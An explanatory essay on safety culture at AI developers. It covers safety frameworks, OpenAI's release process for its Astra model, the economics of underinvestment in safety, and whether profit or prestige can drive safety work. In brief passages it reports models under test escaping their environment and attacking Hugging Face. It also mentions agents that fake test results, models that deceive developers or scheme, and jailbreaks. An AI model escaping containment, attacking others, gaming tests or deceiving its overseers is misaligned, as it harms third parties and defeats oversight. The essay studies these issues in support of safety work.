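# Safety culture at AI companies: can safety work be made prestigious or profitable, and which incentives work?

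## What safety work and safety culture are at an AI company

An AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, which write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each developer has to decide how much money, staff time and computing power to spend on making its models safe rather than on making them more capable and selling them. Safety culture is the set of shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with speed or cost.

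Safety work at these companies comes in roughly four overlapping kinds. Some staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network. They often test a "helpful-only" copy, trained without the usual refusals, because a refusal reveals little about what a model could do. Other staff do alignment research, which aims to make models do what their developers intend. The team lists that companies supplied for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) include several branches of this research, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it acts. A third kind of work is preventing misuse, with filters that block harmful requests and staff who watch for abuse. Finally, security staff protect trained models from theft and, more recently,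 keep models from escaping during tests.

### Frameworks and promises to pause

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such measures remain voluntary, but governments have begun to regulate them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

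The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if no one plans to release it.

Some frameworks have also contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if a model reaches a danger threshold before adequate safeguards exist. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic and several rivals have since weakened these promises.

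### One model's path to release

OpenAI has published more than most about how a release decision works, and in 2026 its model Astra put the procedure under some strain.

At OpenAI, staff ordinarily test a new model and write one report on its capabilities and another on the planned safeguards. According to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reads both, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership and can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit. Safety staff can therefore find a problem, propose a fix and recommend against release, but they have no formal power to forbid it.

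In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Astra had no part in the breach, but Fortune (2026) reported that it was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. On 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

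OpenAI staff had already told a security conference that week that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also began isolating its test environments and monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a system that takes actions by itself). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out further safeguards, including wider monitoring of models' reasoning.

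By 1 September, OpenAI had placed the model at the Critical level and decided to limit its release. It was the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, given suitable tools and access, the model can discover previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems without human direction.

Here a test result changed what the company did, and the company lost some time and probably some sales as a result. It is harder to say how much the written rule contributed. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet the standard, which requires less than building them. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

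The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so it also exposed a gap in any procedure that centres on release. A developer's own staff use new models before the public does. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside experts had finished their safety tests of a recent model only after broad use inside the company had begun. Those experts, who included British and American government testers, had at most two to three weeks of continuous access. OpenAI has the final say over what it publishes about their findings in its report on a model. Tests on that timetable can still improve the safeguards at launch, but they come too late to catch a model that misbehaves inside the company.

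Other companies give the power to stop a release to different bodies, or do not make clear who holds it. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of its executives. At Anthropic, a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company chooses a growing share of the board, so it influences decisions about any given model through the directors it picks. OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this condition when they allowed the company to restructure, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, considers it the most important of the twenty concessions they won. Governments can also intervene, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it cited national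 security and ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release.

### Where the term "safety culture" comes from

People have to use their own judgment when they apply words such as "sufficiently". Nuclear engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster.

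Nobody had written down several vital operating principles for the Chernobyl reactor, so its operators did not violate them when they put it into a dangerously unstable state. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a consultancy's account of the investigations, adds that nobody had told the plant's operating organisation how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power.

The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines the term as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that "as an overriding priority" safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". In practice, managers provide clear responsibilities, enough staff to work without undue haste, an internal safety unit that reports to senior management, and a policy that puts safety above production schedules when the two conflict. Staff then have to respond with alertness and judgement.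 The advisory group wanted better rules, but thought that even good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. It also predicted that every organisation would respond to its advice by saying, "But this is what we do already".

People still don't agree on a single definition. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, lists several, including "the way we do things around here". The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, suggested studying an organisation's culture by looking for places where its behaviour conflicts with its stated values, then asking what drives the behaviour. At an AI developer, one might ask whether a launch date moves when a tester wants another week, or what happened to the last engineer who raised an awkward problem, neither of which can be learned from a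 safety framework.

Safety climate is a narrower idea, meaning what staff say in surveys about how seriously their organisation takes safety. It is the usual measure of safety culture because questionnaires are cheap and habits are hard to observe. But survey answers can differ from the actual culture. If no safety concern has yet threatened an important deadline, employees may sincerely report that their managers put safety first, based on an expectation that has not been tested.

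### Why a company might do too little

A nuclear operator works next to the reactor and so shares the risk of an accident, but most of the people an AI model might harm will never meet its makers. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it an externality. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face had to deal with the breach, and OpenAI doesn't bear the costs of that breach unless somebody makes it pay them.

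Tail risk, the risk of a rare but very large harm, makes matters worse. Suppose that a model brings a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster costing a trillion dollars. The expected cost is a billion dollars a year:

0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion

Yet in 999 years out of 1,000 nothing happens, and the manager who cut the safety budget looks shrewd.

The alignment tax is the loss of usefulness or speed, or the extra cost, that comes with making a model safer. For example, a filter that blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses will also turn away some medical students, and running it adds a little to the cost of every reply. The company bears these losses immediately, while the benefit of preventing harm is distant and goes mostly to strangers.

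This is a reason to expect too little safety work, though it applies to some kinds more than others. A model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell, so developers need no extra incentive to build one.

### How large the effort is

Outsiders do not know how many people, or how much computing power and money, the developers devote to safety. The best recent attempt to count the people is a survey in which the Future of Life Institute asked each company in its index roughly how many full-time technical staff were on its safety research teams. Five of the nine companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". The table shows the answers beside the institute's count of safety papers from 2023 to the end of May 2026.

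| Company | Answer on safety teams | Safety papers | Of these, in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Names teams, no headcount | 46 | 20 |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | 40 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Names two leaders and eight teams or projects, no headcount | 28 | 9 |
| Meta | Names teams, no headcount | 9 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not return the survey | 4 | 2 |
| Z.ai | One "Safety Center", 10+ staff | 0 | 0 |
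| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | Did not return the survey | 0 | 0 |

Even the names of teams go out of date quickly. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, one of the two leaders OpenAI listed, was leaving in July 2026, the month the index came out, as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed and that the leaders for each subject all reported to the head of safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the arrangement itself is not in dispute. The disagreement is over whether it still amounts to a team, so a person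 counting safety teams could record one fewer or no change from the same facts.

A count of safety staff doesn't show what kind of safety work they do. Z.ai described its centre's work as immediate product safety, such as filters and the prevention of "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. Ten people doing that work would add as much to the count as ten people studying whether models deceive their developers.

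The paper counts have different weaknesses. The institute, building on a list by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, included work "plausibly helpful" for averting large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, and left out capability research and papers on factual errors. These criteria are sensible, but applying them takes judgement, and the counts give minor and major papers equal weight. The table omits each company's total research output, so readers can't calculate what share goes to safety. Companies also choose what to publish, so the counts can miss safety work. Z.ai has safety staff but no papers on the list, and security teams have good reason not to disclose their methods.

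There is even less information about computing power. The institute did not ask about it, which is unfortunate because safety researchers cannot run large experiments without access to many chips.

Sums of money can overstate safety work. OpenAI's foundation has promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, out of a planned $25 billion, but the plan covers curing diseases as well as what the foundation calls AI resilience. OpenAI has committed far less, $7.5 million, to what is plainly alignment research by outsiders, through a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created.

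All these measures share the problem that the company decides what to call safety. Critics use the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary product or capability work as progress on safety. This can happen without dishonesty, because much of the work serves both safety and commercial or capability goals. But a reward for "safety" could lead a company to label more of its work as safety without doing much more work that improves safety. The question about incentives is therefore whether safety work can bring a developer enough money or standing that it chooses to do more, and, if so, whether the additional work would reduce the risk of serious harm.

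## The view that customers will pay for safety

Several people who start or fund AI safety companies think safety can pay for itself. They argue that much of the work that protects strangers also protects customers, who will pay for their own protection. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston complains that "safety" has become a dirty word in parts of Silicon Valley and proposes to change that by making safety profitable. Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, now runs the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF), which makes money if the companies it backs succeed.

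Commercial incentives could encourage safety work in four ways, and some may work even if others fail. A developer might earn more from a model that is easier to control. Businesses might avoid a model that could harm them. Other companies might sell tools for testing and monitoring models. And one developer's visible precautions might push its rivals to adopt the same ones.

### A controllable model is a better product

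Suppose a bank wants a model to answer letters from its customers. If the model invents a refund policy, or includes account numbers after the bank has told it not to, the bank can't use it, however capable it is. The bank will pay more for a model trained to avoid these mistakes, which gives the developer a reason to do more of that training. Supporters sometimes call this a negative alignment tax, because the safer model earns more.

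The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges a debate over whether this was "really" safety research, given how much economic value it created. Anthropic argues that it was, partly because several later safety techniques depended on it.

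In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company had no idea at first how it would make money, and then found "synergies" between its safety research and what businesses wanted. Kate Jensen, who runs its operations in the Americas, says many customers choose Anthropic's model, Claude, because they trust it to do what they ask. She says this shouldn't set a product apart but currently does.

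Customers have less reason to pay for some kinds of safety research. Anthropic distinguishes "alignment capabilities" (methods for making models more helpful and honest) from "alignment science" (research on whether those methods worked). A bank would notice if its model became more helpful and honest, but it wouldn't notice a study showing that the model only appears honest, unless the developer acted on it. Anthropic expects to depend more on alignment science if alignment turns out to be hard, so customers may contribute least to the research that a dangerous situation would require.

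### Business buyers fear harm to themselves

A business that lets a model work inside its systems risks having it reveal company secrets, delete a database or produce hate speech under the company's name. The buyer would bear these losses itself, so it has a reason to compare suppliers on safety before signing a contract. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce told Kahn that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure.

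Amodei adds that a developer's incentives depend on whom it sells to. Companies that serve consumers tend to end up selling advertising, he says, which rewards them for making their products addictive, whereas businesses want a tool that works. This may well be true, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses and competes with OpenAI, whose consumer audience is much larger.

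A bank that uses an AI model loses nothing directly if a stranger uses the same model to design a virus. The view therefore depends on the same safeguards protecting both customers and the public. For example, a filter that catches attempts to talk a model out of its rules might protect the bank's records and also stop someone from getting help with a weapon. The bank would then be paying for the public's protection without meaning to. But if preventing the weapon takes separate tests and a separate filter, a bank worried about leaks has little reason to pay for them. Satisfied customers are also weak evidence of demand for safety, since Kahn reports that Claude won business largely by doing tasks such as coding better than its rivals.

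### Selling tools for testing and monitoring

The most careful version of the view concerns companies that sell safety tools to developers and to businesses that use AI. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn argues that some tools can both make money and reduce the risks from much more advanced AI. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive their developers. The piece was published as Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and starting to sell tools that monitor coding agents, so Apollo gains if investors and customers accept the argument.

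By AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, Hobbhahn means AI that could automate safety research, for instance by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months or longer. He is less sure that the argument holds for AI far beyond that level. An "AGI safety product" has to meet five conditions:

- It speeds up safety work directly, and by more than it speeds up work on capabilities.
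- There is a clear hypothesis for why it would still help with AGI.
- It makes the use of the most advanced agents safer, for example by monitoring them.
- Improving it for customers also improves safety at the frontier, the leading edge of AI development.
- It is profitable.

The condition about improvements is probably the hardest to keep meeting as a company grows. Suppose a customer complains that a monitor misses agents that fake their test results. A method that fixes this might also help an AI developer catch a model that is hiding something from its staff. But if the customer asks for a chart of which agents finish fastest, the company could make money by adding one without making anyone safer.

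Hobbhahn's case depends on lessons carrying over from today's models to later ones, and from common problems to rare ones. He expects lessons to carry over to later models because he thinks AGI will come from scaling up current methods. He also expects people to be able to read a future model's exchanges with other software for longer than they can read its reasoning. Solutions to common problems may also help with rare ones. For instance, access controls that stop a dishonest employee could also restrain a misaligned model. A company that works on the common problem sees many more failures and so learns faster.

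The longer version of *The case for AGI safety products* calls this assumption "very load-bearing" and says that anyone who thinks safety needs a theoretical breakthrough should not be convinced. It suggests that agent monitoring is the clearest case, because many businesses will want it and the methods should transfer, but adds that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

The market for AI safety could be large. Hobbhahn notes that computer security is about 5–10% of the IT market and thinks AI safety could reach a similar share, which would be $50–100 billion a year if businesses spent $1 trillion a year on AI. Hobbhahn allows that the share could be much lower if alignment proves easy, or much higher if safety becomes the only obstacle to using AI. Ho (2023), in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, made a similar guess of a mid-to-high single-digit percentage for risk and compliance,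 based on comparisons with finance and cybersecurity. Both estimates rest on analogies, and since businesses buy computer security mainly to protect themselves, the estimates give little idea of what anyone would pay to protect other people.

Hobbhahn also thinks safety work will need more money than charities can easily provide. He estimates that an organisation might be able to spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He also guesses that venture capital moves faster than philanthropy.

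Ralston defines safety companies more broadly. SAIF has invested in Lucid Computing, which verifies where in the world an AI model is running, and in the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents. It also backs Chimera Cybersecurity, which uses AI to defend small businesses from hackers. Chimera may be a good business and may prevent real harm, but selling to small businesses seems unlikely to meet Hobbhahn's condition about the frontier. An investor who counts every such company as "AI safety" could report a thriving industry even if the tools that developers need were still scarce.

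Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes argue for safety startups in an essay for BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety and a programme for new founders. Mawby is building a safety company, and Landes works for BlueDot and helped start the programme, so both gain if more people follow their advice. They concede that "markets are terrible at pricing safety", but claim that companies have more money, more feedback and better ways to reach users than charities or academics do.

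Mawby and Landes compare AI to card payments. All fraud passes through a bank in the end, but shops' card readers, payment processors and card networks can each stop some of it, and relying on banks alone would waste those chances. An AI agent's action also passes through several companies' software before it has any effect. They also think a product can make regulation easier, because a government can more readily require a safeguard that companies can already buy. This seems to be one of their better arguments. It applies even if few companies would buy the product voluntarily, though the law would then be creating much of the demand.

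### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped to influence their rivals as well as their customers. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes their thesis that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded companies build it, so such companies have to stay at the frontier, where competition on safety will push other developers to improve in a "race to the top". Anthropic put the hope more cautiously in 2023, writing that if alignment research makes models more valuable, demonstrating this "may also be useful for incentivizing AI developers to invest more" in safety.

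Suppose one AI company lets outside experts test every model and publishes what they find. A hospital choosing a supplier asks a rival why it doesn't do the same. Researchers who care about safety prefer to work for the first company, and regulators learn that outside testing is feasible. The rival then adopts the practice to remove its disadvantage, and the first company needs a new precaution if it wants to stand out again.

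This works only if outsiders can see the precaution and the company that takes it stays competitive, since nobody copies a company that is losing. This favours precautions that do little to weaken a company's competitive position. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow its development of more capable models only if the whole industry does. If that reading is right, Anthropic does not expect its own example to be enough to make rivals slow down, the precaution that would most weaken a company's competitive position.

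Anthropic has a great deal to gain from the theory. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The race to the top makes balancing the two look easier than it might be, because it gives the company a safety reason to keep building and selling the most capable models, as its stockholders already want.

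### The pull away from safety

People who hold this view know that a company can start with good intentions and drift into other work, which Hobbhahn calls "getting pulled sideways". A startup might sell safety tests to AI developers, find that they pay more for capability tests and practice environments for training models, and gradually switch to selling those. Or it might find too few developers to sell to and turn to ordinary businesses, where it learns little about frontier AI. Hobbhahn admits he worries about his own motivated reasoning, since there is always some argument that a profitable detour will help safety later. One such argument is that capability work will pay for a bigger safety team, and sometimes it will.

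Part of Hobbhahn's answer is that people who care about extreme risks should enter the market early, because founders who care only about profit would arrive too late and drift from their mission more readily. He would also leave theoretical research and most work on AI governance to non-profits and governments, and he suggests that funders pay for six months of exploration before a group decides whether to become a company. These precautions are sensible, but founders who care about extreme risks still need investors, and Hobbhahn doesn't explain what would keep a company to its mission once its investors wanted something else.

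One reader of *The case for AGI safety products* was less worried about drift. The reader pointed out that successful startups often change direction, and that a company that first sells whatever it can may return a year later with the money and staff to build a better safety product. Another reader, who was considering building monitors, worried that they might just make AI more reliable for commercial use, and so more profitable to develop. Someone on Apollo's side replied that monitors could make AI more useful to businesses but were very unlikely to advance the frontier, where hundreds of people already work full-time.

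BlueDot defends mission drift more strongly, arguing that it is often useful because the original mission was a poor one. It says that researchers who live on grants also face bad incentives, such as pleasing their funders and chasing prestigious publications, and can spend years on the wrong problem without finding out, while a company finds out quickly if nobody buys from it.

This is a fair criticism of some research, but sales are a poor guide to the harms that matter most here. Customers can tell a company that its monitor is slow or hard to use, but not much about a disaster that hasn't happened and would mostly hurt other people. A company that follows their feedback could still gradually neglect those harms.

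The BlueDot essay also considers secrecy, since a company has a reason to keep a useful safety technique to itself. The essay argues that the technique might otherwise not exist at all, provided that companies bring new people into the field rather than hiring them away from non-profits. It adds that companies sometimes share, and cites Volvo, which gave away its patent for the three-point seatbelt and so saved an estimated one million lives. According to the essay, Volvo gave up market share by doing this. The example therefore shows that a company can choose to put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't show that safety is profitable.

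Ralston concedes the most. He doubts that purely profit-driven solutions will deal with the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human existence, and he wants public investment and international cooperation to address those dangers.

### What the view predicts

If customers will pay for safety, a buyer choosing between two equally capable models should pick the safer one, even at a somewhat higher price. The models have to be equally capable because otherwise the buyer may be paying for better code. Developers should also lose contracts after serious safety failures, even when the people harmed were not their customers.

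Spending on safety tools should rise towards the share that Hobbhahn and Ho suggest, even where no law requires it. The companies selling these tools should keep improving the parts that help with the most advanced models. If, in a few years, most of them earn their money from capability tests and training environments, commercial pressure will have drawn them away from safety work despite their founders' intentions.

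According to the race-to-the-top theory, developers will copy one another's precautions even when these are expensive. The spread of safety frameworks fits the theory, although government pressure could also explain it. Pause commitments are a harder test because a company that keeps one could lose its lead. If the theory is right, a developer that keeps a strict promise should win customers or staff from those that have weakened theirs.

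Finally, some of the extra money customers pay for safety should go to work they never notice, such as testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or whether it deceives its developer. If the money pays only for reducing invented facts and leaked files, developers will profit from some safety work but still have too little reason to prevent a rare disaster.

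## The view that safety work must become admired work

Customers rarely notice whether a developer has tested its model for deception, but other researchers do, and the people who build AI care what those researchers think. Some people in AI safety therefore want the field to admire safety work more. They argue that if the field's most respected members worked on safety and avoided companies that neglected it, companies would have to take safety more seriously to keep their staff.

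### Why respect could move companies

Few people know how to train and improve the most capable models. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a company that tracks them, found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Far fewer can lead a new line of research, and a company that loses several of those who can may fall behind its rivals.

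The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* reports, citing an industry source, that at least a few hundred top researchers and engineers are "post-money". They could retire, so a company can keep them only if they believe in its vision and leadership. The respect of other researchers may still matter a lot to them, even though a bigger bonus would not. If researchers choose employers partly for esteem, and companies compete to hire them, then a change in what researchers admire should change what companies do.

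Scientists in other fields give up money for the chance to earn recognition. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had several job offers at once, and compared the offers each person received. Firms that let their scientists publish offered 25% less on average. The result depends on comparing offers to the same person, presumably because abler scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

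In *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides, Williams (2015) gives two reasons why firms might let their scientists publish. Scientists may like recognition from their peers, or openness may make a firm's research more productive. The pay discount fits the first reason better, since scientists have little reason to accept less money just because their employer's research is going well. *The Price of Silence* adds that more able and better-trained scientists want more money to give up publishing, as do those who publish to advance knowledge rather than mainly to improve their job prospects. So some of what looks like a desire for esteem may be a desire to do useful science.

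Google DeepMind may be a recent example at an AI company. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 the ratio was about two to one. The decline coincided with stricter rules on publication, including a six-month embargo on some papers. But current and former staff also told Nolan about large cash offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public, and nobody has established how much each cause contributed.

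The same is true of Anthropic's success in hiring. In 2025, the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) lists Anthropic's commitment to safety among the attractions, along with researchers' autonomy and Claude's popularity with programmers. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that new recruits come for the money rather than the mission.

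Researchers have sometimes used their bargaining power collectively. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) attributes that power largely to a small pool of talent, and points to a strong shared culture that helps researchers act as a group. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US military AI project. But *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites some evidence that large AI companies have since taken on more military work with less resistance from staff. This suggests that a norm against such work can weaken after it has succeeded, even while talent remains scarce.

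There is less evidence that esteem motivates executives. Many of them started as researchers, still know the same people and are already rich, so they probably care what their peers think. But an executive can also earn admiration by building the most powerful AI first. According to Fortune (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that half of his direct reports had turned down Meta. Chen suggested that researchers stay because they believe in OpenAI's direction and its chances of reaching artificial general intelligence first. This supports the idea that researchers care about more than money, but what these researchers admire may speed up the race.

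### Ways to raise the standing of safety work

The most ambitious proposal is to create a lasting prestige gap, in which researchers admire safety work more than capabilities work. Its supporters compare capabilities research to a job at a fossil fuel company, which may pay well but earns little admiration. They doubt that donors could outbid the richest AI companies for staff, but think a prestige gap might attract researchers to safety work without higher pay.

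Critics reply that capability researchers already have money, status and problems they enjoy working on, and that some leading researchers have spent many hours on the arguments about AI risk without being persuaded. A campaign to convert them could also seem strange or offensive and make them less receptive. Supporters answer that perhaps fewer than a thousand people drive most progress, so the campaign wouldn't have to convert the whole field.

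Nor do they have to move most of its effort. *Reshaping the AI Industry*, an essay on how to influence AI researchers, uses an old estimate of one safety paper for every 49 others. On that estimate, safety gets 2% of the field's effort, so if every researcher gave it another 2% of their time, the hours spent on safety would double:

2% + 2% = 4%

Capability work would fall only from 98% to 96%, so the main benefit of attracting researchers would be more safety work. The shift would have little effect on the speed of AI development unless the people who moved were unusually productive.

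*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote in 2022, argues that money alone won't attract top researchers to companies or donor-funded projects, since many of them chose universities over better-paid jobs. They are drawn to interesting problems with a clear measure of success. The series also advises safety advocates to contribute more than they complain, because researchers tend to dismiss warnings from people who have done little for the field.

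For example, a developer might want an image model to detect when a picture is unlike anything in its training data. A safety researcher can collect unusual pictures, devise a way to score models on them and invite others to get better scores. A student can then publish an improvement without holding any view about human extinction. Hendrycks and three colleagues had already written a list of such problems for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of extinction risk.

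*Reshaping the AI Industry* also recommends posing alignment problems in a form the industry already rewards. It argues that people choose jobs for respect, pay, flexibility and good colleagues as well as for moral reasons, but that these attractions would probably work better on newcomers than on the best-known researchers. This is a problem for the talent argument, because companies compete hardest for the people who may be least likely to switch.

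Prizes and conference awards could give safety researchers recognition that other researchers understand. In 2022, a workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, offered $50,000 for its best papers and another $50,000 for good explanations of how a paper related to existential risk. Awards can also go to work that questions alignment research. In 2026, ICML, another major conference, gave one to Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann for arguing that alignment methods can also serve censorship and manipulation, according to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026).

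Conference judgements are noisy, though. In 2014, two NeurIPS committees separately reviewed the same tenth of the submissions. Each rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77.5% expected if they had chosen at random. Prizes work best when judges can easily check a solution, so they are better suited to a device for verifying what a data centre is doing than to a claim to have solved alignment.

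Academic posts would offer safety researchers a longer career. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that universities have mentors and public credibility, and that writing papers forces researchers to offer concrete solutions to specific problems. Some readers replied that the pressure to publish rewards researchers for choosing small problems they can finish quickly, and that much of the important work in AI happens outside universities.

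Companies could also give safety researchers titles as senior as those of the people who build new models. A young researcher would then see that safety work can lead to the top of the company. This option is appealing because titles cost little, but Axios reports that companies struggle to keep elite researchers even with prestigious titles, and a title doesn't necessarily bring the power to delay a release.

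### Fashionable and mislabelled work

Admiration may draw people to whatever work gets noticed, including quick papers with large claims. Critics see this in the surge of interest in interpretability research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Hendrycks called the surge "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Language researchers complained that newcomers paid too little attention to mainstream research and so rediscovered existing methods. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its interpretability work.

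Dan Braun similarly complains that jobs and funding favour unambitious safety research. Braun guesses that one independent researcher could earn at least ten times as much by joining an AI company and doing less ambitious work. Others in the discussion agreed about jobs but not about funding. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, recalled about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical research aimed at stronger safety guarantees. Another participant thought that ambitious interpretability research had probably harmed the field by taking people away from better projects. Such disagreements among well-informed people make it hard to give prestige to the right work.

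Prestige also gives people a reason to relabel their existing work as safety work. One reader of *The role of academia in AI Safety* predicted that a university with money for a professorship in AGI safety would fund whatever its professors were already doing, then put "AGI safety" in its press releases.

Supporters reply that better standards can limit this. *Pragmatic AI Safety* proposes giving credit only for improvements in safety beyond those that come from general ability. Image models show why this matters. Models that classify ordinary pictures better also tend to be better at spotting unusual ones, so a company could report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. In the data behind the series, the trend implied that even a perfect classifier would score only about 88% at spotting unusual pictures, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The relevant measure is therefore:

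safety gain = actual score − score expected from general ability

If a model's general ability predicts a score of 80% and a new method raises the score to 85%, the method is credited with five percentage points. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) adds the X-Risk Sheet, a worksheet on which researchers assess how their paper bears on existential risk.

*Reshaping the AI Industry* calls this too strict. It accepts work that also advances capabilities, as long as the work advances them no faster than whatever the researcher would otherwise have done. That may be reasonable for one researcher, but a company could use the same argument to relabel much of its ordinary research as safety work.

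The standards look useful for preventing capabilities research from being relabelled as safety research, but they seem to do little to stop researchers from crowding into fashionable topics. Interpretability research, for example, might add nothing to capabilities and still attract too many people. Scores also can't be used to reward work that nobody knows how to measure, such as much of the research on whether a far more capable model would deceive people. If only measurable progress earns respect, researchers have a reason to neglect that work.

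### Lending a company respectability

Respected safety staff may also make a reckless company look responsible. Transformer describes a form of safetywashing in which company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, then present their own safety research as a reason to trust them to build it quickly. This message is more convincing when the company employs researchers whom outsiders admire. The company could benefit even if it ignored their advice.

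The reply is that admired researchers give a company legitimacy only for as long as they are willing to stay, and they can take their reputations elsewhere. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. The departure of someone less respected would have been easier to ignore.

Making safety work admired helps only if safety researchers can speak honestly. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked research for unflattering implications, and that this discouraged some projects before they began. A former researcher there also said that claims about the benefits of AI were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. If outsiders hear only the approved findings, they may keep trusting the company after its own researchers have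 stopped. When a researcher resigns, the company also loses someone who might have argued against a dangerous release.

### A field that admires itself

Prestige depends on who gives it, and critics say that AI safety researchers rely too much on one another's approval. Many live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, share friends and funders, and publish first on their own forums. The publication Transformer warns that such a group can mistake agreement for truth. Transformer is itself tied to the field through its main funder, Coefficient Giving, which has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024.

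Some scientists compare research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, to the ape-language research of about fifty years ago, when scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. These critics take the risk of scheming seriously, but note that most of the papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect very powerful AI soon. More prestige within that group could make the problem worse, because young researchers would have even more reason to find what its senior members expect.

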